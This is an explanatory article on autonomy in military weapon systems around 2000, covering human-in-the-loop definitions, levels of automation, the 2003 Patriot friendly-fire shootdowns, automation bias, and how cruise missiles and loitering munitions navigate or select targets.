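# Autonomous weapons and machine decision-making in the military systems of the early 2000s

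## What did "autonomous" and "in the loop" mean for a weapon around 2000?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Some armed forces owned weapons of roughly this kind well before 2000, mostly for shooting down incoming missiles and aircraft. In many more of their weapons, software did part of the work of an attack and people did the rest. By the mid-2000s, military software classified objects on radar, recommended or launched interceptors, steered missiles, routed messages and flew simulated aircraft. The United States has published more about such systems than any other country, so most of the evidence is American. It's hard to say how much these machines decided, partly because engineers, officers and campaigners have used the same words in different senses.

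### The steps of an attack

An attack involves several decisions. For example, when a warship's radar detects an object in the air, the ship's computer starts a track, a record of the object's position, speed and assigned identity. A person or a program then classifies the track by type, such as airliner, fighter or anti-ship missile. Someone or something selects a target from the tracks that look hostile. The remaining steps are deciding to attack it, firing, and assessing whether the shot worked. An engagement is one attack on one target, from the decision to fire to the result.

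*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and security journal Just Security, divides this "kill chain" into three links instead: identify, track and engage. The longer list is more useful in one respect because it separates selection from decision. A computer may rank one track as the top threat while an officer still has to approve the engagement.

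A machine or a person can do any of the steps. On the warship, software might detect and classify, an officer might select and decide, and software might then aim and fire. A soldier with a heat-seeking missile does nearly everything by eye, and the missile does only the final chase. In both cases a human decided and a computer guided the weapon, so we learn little from knowing either fact. It also matters a good deal who did the earlier steps, because an officer who approves an attack on a track labelled "missile" is relying on the label.

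### Automatic, automated, autonomous

The terms "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" overlap, and writers often swap them. In the most common usage, an automatic device gives one fixed response to one simple trigger, as a landmine does. An automated system applies a longer set of rules to several kinds of input, as an air-defence computer does when it evaluates a track's speed, height and heading. An autonomous system receives a goal and some limits, and works out for itself how to reach the goal.

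The term "autonomous" has no sharp boundary. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, defines autonomy as what lets an action be automatic or, within programmed boundaries, "self-governing". The Board traced the engineering use of the word to the fly-ball governor, a pair of spinning weights that regulates a steam engine and that nobody would call intelligent.

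For weapons, a better test is who picks the target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the official American definitions rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less on how sophisticated the technology is. A very sophisticated missile may therefore not count as autonomous if a person chose its target. A mine might count, though it is very crude, because nobody chooses who steps on it. This may be why the Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes mines by name.

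### In, on and out of the loop

The term "loop" comes from control engineering, where it means the cycle from sensing to action and back to sensing. A person is in the loop if he or she must approve each attack before it happens. A person is on the loop if the machine attacks unless that person stops it in time. This covers both a supervisor who has three seconds to object and one who has three minutes, though the second has far more opportunity to intervene. People are out of the loop if no one can approve or stop an individual attack after the weapon is activated.

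Official American classes arrived only in November 2012, with the first version of the directive, but they sort the older weapons well enough. The Congressional Research Service matches them to the loop terms as follows:

- A semi-autonomous weapon (in the loop) engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon (on the loop) selects and engages targets itself, while an operator can monitor it and halt the engagement.
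- An autonomous weapon (out of the loop) can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

The Pentagon's 2023 definition of autonomous weapons expressly includes operator-supervised weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. A missile-defence battery that fires by itself while a crew watches is therefore officially an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the 2012 text said "human operator" and the 2023 text says only "operator". This change has caused some confusion, but the newer text defines an operator as a person.

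The loop terms don't match the policy classes exactly. A "fire and forget" missile flies to its target without help after launch, and perhaps no one can call it back, but it still counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target beforehand. Weapons sent against a group of targets are harder to classify. According to Just Security, the department's examples of a specific group include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Suppose a commander sends drones against such a formation, but twenty minutes later the tanks have scattered to find cover and the drones are hunting for single tanks in the area. The definition doesn't settle whether the commander has still selected the targets. The example is recent, but the same difficulty applies to any weapon that searches an area for a type of object.

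A weapon can belong to more than one class. The directive allows for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and the US Army's Patriot air-defence system already had an automatic and a semi-automatic mode around 2000. Whether a person was in the loop at a given time therefore depended on the mode in use as well as the weapon.

### Ten levels of automation

Engineers and psychologists already had a finer scale. It grew out of research on supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system and monitors it instead of operating it directly. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) describes such jobs as giving operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The scale goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people remotely steer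 underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, rather than weapons. Most later writers use the version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table paraphrases that version and adds the loop terms in the last column.

| Level | What the computer does | Nearest loop term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action | In |
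| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | In |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | On |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Out |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if the person asks | Out |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | Out |
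| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Out |

For weapons, the important distinction is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, management by consent, the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator approves. At level 6, management by exception, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action. An attentive operator with plenty of time might produce the same attacks under either arrangement. But if the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or overload, the attack goes ahead only under management by exception.

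Levels 7 to 10 differ only in what the person learns about the action. That information matters more for an underwater robot, whose operator can correct its next move, than for a missile that has already hit something. Still, a crew that learns of a mistaken shot can hold back the next one.

Parasuraman and colleagues also saw that a single number was not enough to describe a machine's level of automation. They split the work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and allowed each its own level. The steps of an attack fit this scheme fairly well. Detection is acquisition, classification is analysis, selection and decision are together the choice of action, and firing carries it out. Assessment starts the cycle again with new information.

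The Harpy is an Israeli drone that from the early 1990s could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the American definition. People decide whether, when and towards what area to launch it, so the choice to launch sits near the bottom of the scale. After launch, all four functions run without an operator, which puts each of them at level 7 or above. Whether the exact level is 7 or 10 matters little, because the drone destroys itself when it attacks. Calling the whole weapon "level 10" would leave out the human decision to launch it, but an accurate description also needs to include that no person picked the particular radar.

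### The case against levels

By 2012 the Defense Science Board wanted the Defense Department to stop using levels of autonomy. It had reviewed many department-funded studies of these levels and judged the studies unhelpful to designers, even counterproductive.

One of its complaints was that people had misread Sheridan. His scale provided terms for describing how an operator and a computer were interacting at a given moment. Planners had treated it as a series of development stages, as if a vehicle ran at one level for a whole mission and each new model should reach a higher one. In practice, a mission consists of many functions that run at the same time and change as it goes on. Some need a person in the loop while the computer handles others, so a system may be at several levels at once.

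The Board also thought the ladder led to bad designs. Programs that aimed at the next level put their effort into the computer and neglected how the computer and operator worked as a team. It said the resulting designs were brittle, needed extra staff to fill the gaps, and coped badly with unforeseen conditions. It proposed to examine three things in every design instead: which people, from vehicle operator to mission commander, the automation serves; how the division of work shifts over the phases of a mission; and which trade-offs the designers make. One trade-off it lists is between optimality and resilience, since software tuned to give very precise results in situations its designers understand tends to fail in others.

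Much of this criticism is persuasive, but it applies more to the ladder than to the model of 2000, which already gave each function its own level. By "no fully autonomous systems", the Board meant that people supervise every system to some degree. That is hard to deny in the broad sense that people built the weapon, set its limits and switched it on, but it doesn't establish whether anyone could have stopped a particular missile from hitting a particular aircraft. The Board's task, moreover, was to find ways to use autonomy more aggressively, and it regarded fear of uncontrolled machines as an obstacle to adoption. For a person worried about mistaken attacks, the main question is still who could have stopped a particular one, and the ten levels do help to put that question clearly.

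### What counted as artificial intelligence

Around 2000, "AI" covered a loose family of methods. Unlike today's chatbots, most of the military's AI systems worked from knowledge that people had entered by hand.

The simplest method was to ask experts how they judged a case and turn their answers into if-then rules, such as "if a track is descending fast towards the ship and does not answer a radio query, raise its threat score". A large collection of such rules was called an "expert system". Another method was template matching, in which software compares sensor data with stored descriptions and declares a match when the similarity passes a threshold. This is the basic form of automatic target recognition (ATR) when the descriptions are of military targets. A third method was search. A chess program, for example, considers its possible moves, the replies to each and the replies to those,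 and drops sequences that look hopeless to keep the number manageable. Planning programs searched through possible routes, schedules and deliveries in a similar way.

Speech recognisers already learned from recordings, and researchers had trained neural networks for years, but learning from data seems to have played little part in fielded weapons. As late as 2012, the Defense Science Board found that military research and procurement had concentrated on navigation and had not produced advances in perception, planning or learning that would help forces use the machines' reach. So when a weapon of this period chose badly, engineers could usually hope to find the rule or threshold responsible. The problem was more often that the people who wrote the rule had not foreseen the situation.

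### A claim from 2005

Some contemporaries, including Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor of speech-recognition and reading software, thought military AI was already well advanced. Kurzweil (1993) wrote in a magazine column, *May the Smartest Machine Win*, that cruise missiles were programmed to recognise mountains, bodies of water and buildings on the way to their targets. He argued that search alone could play chess, but that weapons that fought each other would need advanced pattern recognition and the ability to devise their own tactics, abilities he placed in the future.

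Twelve years later, in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil called the US military an avid user of AI and gave a list. Four items on it concern the work of armed forces in general:

- Pattern-recognition software guides "autonomous weapons such as cruise missiles" over distances of thousands of miles, accurately enough to pick out one building or even a single window.
- The army has developed prototypes of self-organising communication networks, which configure thousands of nodes automatically when a platoon lands in a new place.
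- Expert systems, combined with methods for reasoning about probabilities and for evolving better solutions by trial and selection, plan complex supply chains as battlefield needs change.
- AI systems routinely simulate the performance of weapons, including nuclear bombs and missiles.

Kurzweil sat on a group that advised the army on its scientific research, so he was in a position to know something about this. He was also an enthusiast, and he gave each item only a sentence or two. He described the networks as prototypes, but presented the missiles, the supply planning and the simulations as already in use. His use of "autonomous" also differs from the later policy's. He conceded that the relevant details of the terrain go into the missile ahead of time, and credited the software with coping with changes in weather and ground cover along the way. Such a missile can adapt well in flight,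 but if a person chose the target building before launch, it is a semi-autonomous weapon under the American definitions.

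## How did air defences decide when to fire, and why did Patriot shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

Armed forces automated air defence early, mostly because people are too slow for it. A missile that comes over the horizon 25 kilometres from a warship and flies at 300 metres a second will hit in about 83 seconds. In that time someone or something has to notice it, classify it, choose a weapon and fire, and the interceptor has to fly out. If several missiles arrive together, the crew has to do all of this for each one at once. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* makes the general point that a person in this process adds delay, which makes interception less likely.

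When an air-defence system fails to stop a real missile, many people can die. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud struck an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The US Army's Patriot system should have intercepted it. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Army investigators blamed a timing error that made the system track incoming missiles less precisely the longer its computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. Anyone who wants to make an air-defence system less likely to fire by mistake therefore has to consider how many more real missiles would get through.

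### From detection to launch

Phalanx is a radar-guided rotary cannon, a ship's last defence at a range of about a mile. Its radar searches for fast objects that are closing on the ship, and its computer evaluates their speed and course. In automatic operation it then aims, fires, tracks its own bullets by radar, corrects its aim and stops when the target is gone. The crew mostly decides in advance whether to let it fire, by switching the automatic mode on or off. In manual operation the gun tracks a target but fires only when an operator gives the command.

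The US Navy's Aegis system defends a much larger area. Its powerful radar and computers track many objects, and its missiles can reach aircraft tens of miles away. Officers set its rules beforehand in "doctrine statements". A statement might cover any object that comes from a certain direction, flies above a certain speed and gives no friendly identification. In the less automatic settings, a person orders each engagement, but in the most automatic, Auto-Special, the ship fires at any object that fits an active statement unless someone intervenes.

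Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as older weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. Patriot has the fullest public record of the three, largely because of its accidents. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes a Patriot battery as a set of launchers, a radar and a manned control station. The computer calculates each object's height, speed and trajectory, and uses these to label aircraft as friendly or hostile, distinguish types of missile and predict where a missile will land. The battery also sends a coded radio query, known as IFF ("identification friend or foe"), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically.

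An officer and another soldier sit side by side in the control station and watch the computer's conclusions appear as symbols on their screens. The second soldier uses a joystick to "hook" a symbol and begin to identify it. A soldier explained this step to Riggs, a television journalist embedded with a Patriot battalion in 2003, who reported it in *Blue On Blue* (2004).

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode (level 5 of the ten-level scale), an operator must approve each engagement, while in automatic mode (level 6), an operator can only veto. In either mode, the software has already classified the track by the time anyone has to decide, and an operator can still abort the missile in flight.

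One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that they had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Nothing friendly was likely to be up there, and in a nuclear war a government would accept nearly any risk of a mistaken shot. Patriot worked much lower, among aircraft of all kinds. When the Army introduced it in 1984, the guidance was to leave the automatic mode off. In 1991, crews used the mode against Scuds because ballistic missiles moved too fast for people to handle each step. Hawley heard anecdotes of near misses on friendly aircraft from that war, but the Army was pleased with the automatic mode and kept relying on it.

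### The warning from the Vincennes

The Army also had a warning in the Navy's experience. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members believed it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them, although the ship's own data showed that it was climbing. A person gave the order to fire, and the Navy's investigation found that the Aegis system had performed well.

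*Machine Failing* argues that such findings test software too narrowly, because a program can meet every written requirement and still present information so badly that a crew under stress misreads it. The study traces the Vincennes accident to the stage when officials and contractors specified what the software should do, with too little contact between the developers and the sailors who would use it.

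Specialists in human error discussed the case widely. But in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reviewed two decades of the Army's own studies of how soldiers and Patriot worked together and found no mention of it.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet as the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The best public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

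Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It identified such missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and were so broad that a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The board thought the Army should have set much tighter criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

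The Patriot crew saw the symbol of an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no answer and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered, had a fault that the pilot and navigator didn't know about, most likely a power supply failure. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it, which may be partly because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The battery could reach its battalion only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so the soldiers had poor information about what else was in the air.

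Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The RAF board says they had about one minute, and that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. Perhaps the board counted from the first symbol and Hawley from some later point, but neither explains the figure. The difference matters because a minute might have been enough to call the next battery.

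It is also unclear which mode the battery was in. The Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew launched the missile, which suggests a deliberate act, but Hawley's account of the days that followed implies that automatic mode was normal at the time. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode". In the RAF summary, autonomous operation means that the battery was working without its usual links to headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself.

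The two governments stressed different causes. US Central Command blamed the transponder and found no negligence by the battery's crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board treated the transponder as one of several contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the planning of air routes. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported a suggestion that the Tornado had missed the zone set aside for returning aircraft. The board found that the aircraft had followed the published procedures for speed and height, though planners might have chosen another route if they had considered the Patriot positions. The RAF's longer list is more convincing because transponders sometimes fail, and one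 such failure should not be enough to kill two people.

### The F-16

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the pilot fired a radar-seeking missile first and disabled the battery. AP's *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported no American casualties.

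Much less is known about this case. The radar locked on, but the newspaper accounts don't establish whether a soldier had commanded the lock, which mode the battery was in, or whether a launch would have followed. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that investigators would look at the possibility that the radar was in an automated mode, in which it could lock on without an operator.

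The pilot also made a mistake, and he made it without a computer deciding for him. He apparently thought the battery was Iraqi. As Coyle pointed out, he probably knew that a ground-based missile system's radar was tracking him, and he may have had no way to tell whose it was. Coyle thought the pilot did the right thing. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had been in much the same position, with an apparent threat, little time and nobody to ask.

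### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This was meant to give people a second look before each shot.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk from a mission over central Iraq when two Patriot missiles destroyed his aircraft near Karbala and killed him. According to Central Command's account, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which recorded the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each unit's report made the others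 more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

Hawley describes the last step differently. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and he either didn't know this or forgot it in the rush. The system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. Unnamed sources had already given Riggs much the same account. They added that a soldier could have pressed a tab to see whether the track was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but that the Patriots had launched before anyone could check.

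In a third version, from a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses study cited by Brookings, the system recommended a shot and the operator approved it "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". In two of the versions, then, a person was in the loop, either ordering the launch or approving the computer's recommendation. In Hawley's, the operator was on the loop without realising it, and set off a launch he did not intend. Hawley's version is probably the most accurate. He read documents from the official inquiries and later talked to the officer who had led the Army's, and his account fits what Riggs heard from the unit. But it may be impossible to be certain, because none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working.

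The accounts also disagree on what the software got wrong. Central Command wrote that it mistook the aircraft for a missile. In Hawley's later account, radar interference produced a false track where there was no missile, and the interceptor flew towards it, switched on its own seeker as it approached, and found the F/A-18. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT and a longstanding critic of Patriot, suggested to MIT Technology Review that batteries close together had picked up each other's radar signals, and that their computers had then linked the resulting false targets to real aircraft. If he was right, the agreement between the batteries was much weaker evidence than it seemed to the soldiers, because the same interference had affected their radars.

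According to Riggs's sources, the battery known as Alpha, about 100 miles to the south, saw White's lead aircraft change on the screen from an unknown target to a ballistic missile. The officers had orders to launch, but they waited, examined the flight data and held their fire. They handled the problem better than the crew near Karbala that fired, but they also had more time, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

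### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board (2005) published a short summary of its classified review of Patriot in the war. The board first reported that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Other sensors confirmed eight of the interceptions, and the ninth was probably a success. None of the missiles caused any damage or loss of life.

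The Board then identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system "performed very poorly", as it already had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems did not reliably exchange and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and operators had learned to trust the software. That protocol would have suited a heavy missile attack, but the 30 days of war brought nine missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition sorties, in a region with some 60 Patriot units. The Board pointed out that possible observations of friendly aircraft numbered in the millions, so even a very rare error could kill someone.

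The arithmetic deserves a closer look, because it explains how a rather accurate classifier can be wrong in a large share of the cases where it reports a missile. Let *N* be the number of friendly sorties, *e* the chance that the software misreads one of them as a missile, and *M* the number of real missiles, all of which it recognises. The share of "missile" tracks that are really friendly aircraft is then

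*Ne* / (*Ne* + *M*).

If the software misread 1 sortie in 10,000, it would mistake about 4 of the 41,000 sorties for missiles. Added to the 9 real missiles, these would make about 31% of its "missiles" friendly aircraft. The table varies these assumptions. All the error rates are hypothetical, as are the 900 missiles in the last row, which represent a heavy attack.

| Assumed error rate | False missiles in 41,000 sorties | Real missiles | Friendly share of "missile" tracks |
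|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 900 | 0.5% |

The second and last rows describe the same software with the same error rate. A crew that fires at every missile symbol is nearly always right in the heavy attack but wrong almost a third of the time in the light one. The Army had prepared its crews for the heavy attack. In 2003 the share of missile symbols that were wrong may have been higher than in the second row, because interference also produced missile tracks where there was no aircraft. Riggs reported hundreds of these false tracks. Even 100 of them alongside 9 real missiles would have made about 92% of the missile symbols wrong.

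### Why the crews believed the screen

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how his branch had come to this point and how soldiers could stay alert for "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent much of 2004 on these questions in what became the Patriot Vigilance project. They read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

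The project reported that US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, and that 2 of them (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Measured against all friendly sorties, Patriot shot down about 1 in 20,000. Both figures are correct. The rate per engagement is more useful for judging whether a crew should have trusted a decision to fire, and the rate per sortie for judging how much danger a pilot was in. Neither can be very precise, because there were only two accidents.

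Hawley traced the shootdowns to causes that began long before the war. Designers automated whatever they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Hawley calls this "undisciplined automation". Operational tests then showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully correct the fault, and the training courses did not warn operators about it. After Patriot's apparent success in 1991, its units developed a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. The result was automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on automated systems that psychologists had also found in the laboratory.

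This is a reconstruction after the event, and it can't show how much each cause contributed. Hawley also had a view to defend, since he had written a paper in 1992 warning against the automatic mode. But the paper is also a reason to take him seriously, because a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Riggs's sources also provide some indirect support. The day after White's death, the screen of the battery that had fired showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. With the same equipment and level of training, a change in the crew's beliefs was enough to prevent another launch.

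It is unclear whether better management could have prevented the accidents. Hawley calls them "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen eventually in very complicated systems. *Machine Failing* puts more weight on avoidable choices during development, when contractors wrote the software and soldiers saw it too late to change much. It quotes Hawley on an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded the panel anyway, because it had already spent the money. The two explanations are partly compatible, since some accident was perhaps inevitable, but a battery facing Iraq did not need to be loaded with criteria for the whole world's anti-radiation missiles.

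### Was the automation worth it?

The case for automation rests on the nine missiles. If even one had carried a chemical warhead, as American commanders feared, it could have killed far more than three people. Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts that a large salvo could overwhelm people who insist on approving each shot. People are also unreliable at identifying targets without computers. In a study of recent American operations, CNA (2018) found that friendly fire caused 17% of US casualties during major combat in Iraq in 2003, and that mistaken identity was behind about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan.

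Critics doubted Patriot's 2003 record. In 1991 the Army had claimed that Patriot intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, a figure it later cut to 24, while a congressional study found good evidence for no more than four. Postol told the Los Angeles Times in 2003 that he would believe the new claims only when he saw the data. The Defense Science Board's review partly answers him, since it relied on other sensors and counted conservatively, but the full report is secret. The Iraqi missiles were also fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. The Board admitted this but thought their short range and the fear of chemical warheads still made them somewhat demanding targets.

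Critics do better to accept the nine interceptions and question whether they required so much automation. Coyle pointed out that no Iraqi aircraft were flying, so any aircraft in the sky was almost certainly American or British. He said that if Patriot couldn't tell a missile from an aeroplane, it needed much more restrictive rules. The crews didn't think they were shooting at aircraft, but there was sometimes time to check. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reported that Patriot units held fire on six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land, and Alpha battery had time to look at a speed. Nobody has shown whether all nine interceptions would still have succeeded if an operator had had to look at the flight data and press a button each time.

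### What the Army changed

After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred it from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller approved the shot. Hawley notes that getting approval would often take too long against a ballistic missile, and that the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight, but Central Command announced that it would discipline no one.

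The most direct technical remedy was a feature called Weapon Safe, which Hawley described in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) as a replacement for leaving launchers on standby. With Weapon Safe on, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement, and readying a launcher no longer amounts to an order to fire. This returns the system from level 6 to level 5. It was also what the Defense Science Board had in mind when it asked for more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training.

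The Army also tried a larger team in the battalion's command post, so that the decision no longer fell to two people in a van. It added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught trainees to question the computer's classification. The results were mixed. In a 2006 operational test of new software, Hawley's team still saw simulated attacks on friendly aircraft far too often. In 2017 he judged that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training and still moved soldiers on before they became experts.

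A later Army manual, which Brookings quotes, allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. They may engage ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode, and typically do. The rule protects an aircraft only if the software recognises it as one, so it would not have saved either jet in 2003, when the screens showed one as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

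### The South African gun

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise at Lohatlha, in the Northern Cape. The gun, an Oerlikon with two 35-millimetre barrels, swung round and fired along the line of soldiers beside it. A radar and computer could aim this type of gun, and early press reports raised the possibility of a software fault. The accident has since appeared in many lists of people killed by robots.

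South Africa's defence ministry later blamed a mechanical failure, though some commentators continued to suspect the electronics. If the ministry was right, the gun broke while it was loaded and firing, and no computer mistook the soldiers for a target. Such a failure can also happen to a weapon with no computer.

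## Which weapons could find and choose their own targets?

Air-defence systems wait for targets to fly towards them, but other weapons travel to their targets. By 2000, many of these steered themselves for at least part of the way. Some steered to a target that a person had chosen, while others went to an area and attacked anything they detected there that matched a description. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by a Swedish peace-research institute, therefore treats guided munitions separately from loitering weapons, which circle over an area until they detect something to attack.

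Few weapons chose among targets. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) found that at least 30 countries had defensive systems with supervised automatic modes, but they called weapons that select and engage targets on their own "a few rare exceptions".

The boundary between weapons that choose their own targets and weapons that don't isn't sharp. In *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, Watts (2007) calls the Sidewinder, an American heat-seeking air-to-air missile, entirely autonomous once a pilot has launched it. But the pilot must first bring the target's heat into the seeker's view and get within range, so the missile has little opportunity to hit anything else. A useful test is what a weapon would do if its intended target had left and something similar stood nearby. A cruise missile would hit the empty spot, while a weapon that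 searches for targets might well hit the similar object.

### How Tomahawk found its way

Tomahawk is a cruise missile that the US Navy fires from ships and submarines at targets many hundreds of miles away. It works out its position mainly by measuring its accelerations and adding them up. Small errors accumulate, so after an hour the missile could be well off course.

Terrain contour matching corrects this drift. Planners load the missile with grids of ground heights for several patches along the route. As the missile crosses a patch, it measures the height of the ground below, and its computer finds the strip of the grid with the smallest average difference from these readings. Real profiles are much longer, but if three readings are 40, 55 and 90 metres, a strip of 42, 53 and 91 differs by less than 2 metres on average, while a strip of 60, 58 and 70 differs by about 14. The missile is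 probably over the first strip, and the computer adjusts the course to match. The method works badly over flat desert, where the strips look much alike.

Nearer the target, Tomahawk uses scene matching. A camera photographs the ground, and the computer reduces the photograph to a pattern of black and white cells. It then slides the pattern over a stored image to find where the most cells match. This gives a much more precise position than terrain matching does. In the 1990s the Navy added satellite navigation (GPS), which made planning quicker.

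All of these methods locate the missile without identifying what is at the target. If civilians had moved into a command post the night before, the missile would still have hit it. The pattern recognition that Kurzweil credited to cruise missiles was therefore recognition of the landscape.

Tactical Tomahawk, the version the Navy fielded in 2004, added a two-way satellite link. Controllers could send the missile to one of 15 stored alternative targets or to new coordinates, keep it circling while they decided, and receive a picture from its camera. With earlier versions, people made their last decision at launch, so the newer electronics gave them more control over the attack.

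### Four weapons that searched

Harpy, the Israeli anti-radar drone, flies to an area that its operators have programmed and circles there. Its receiver picks up radio signals, and its computer compares them with a stored library of radar types. If one matches, the drone dives at the transmitter and explodes. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares Harpy with HARM, an American missile that also homes on radars but has only a short time to find one, so the people who fire it usually need a fairly good idea of where the radar is. Harpy's longer flight lets it find sites that nobody knew about.

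Harpy's trigger is fairly narrow, since few civilians operate an air-defence radar, and the danger is more to friendly forces. In 2003 an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery near Najaf after mistaking its radar for an Iraqi one. A Harpy could presumably make the same mistake if a friendly radar resembled an entry in its library.

The Sensor Fuzed Weapon is an American cluster bomb for use against columns of vehicles. Each bomb releases ten cylinders that descend by parachute, and each cylinder throws out four spinning warheads. As a warhead spins, its infrared sensor sweeps the ground. If the sensor detects the heat of a vehicle, the warhead fires a slug of metal down into it, but engine heat doesn't distinguish a tank from a bus. According to AirVectors, a website on military aviation, a later seeker could also detect parked vehicles whose engines were cold. This made the weapon harder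 to evade, but it also meant that more objects could set it off.

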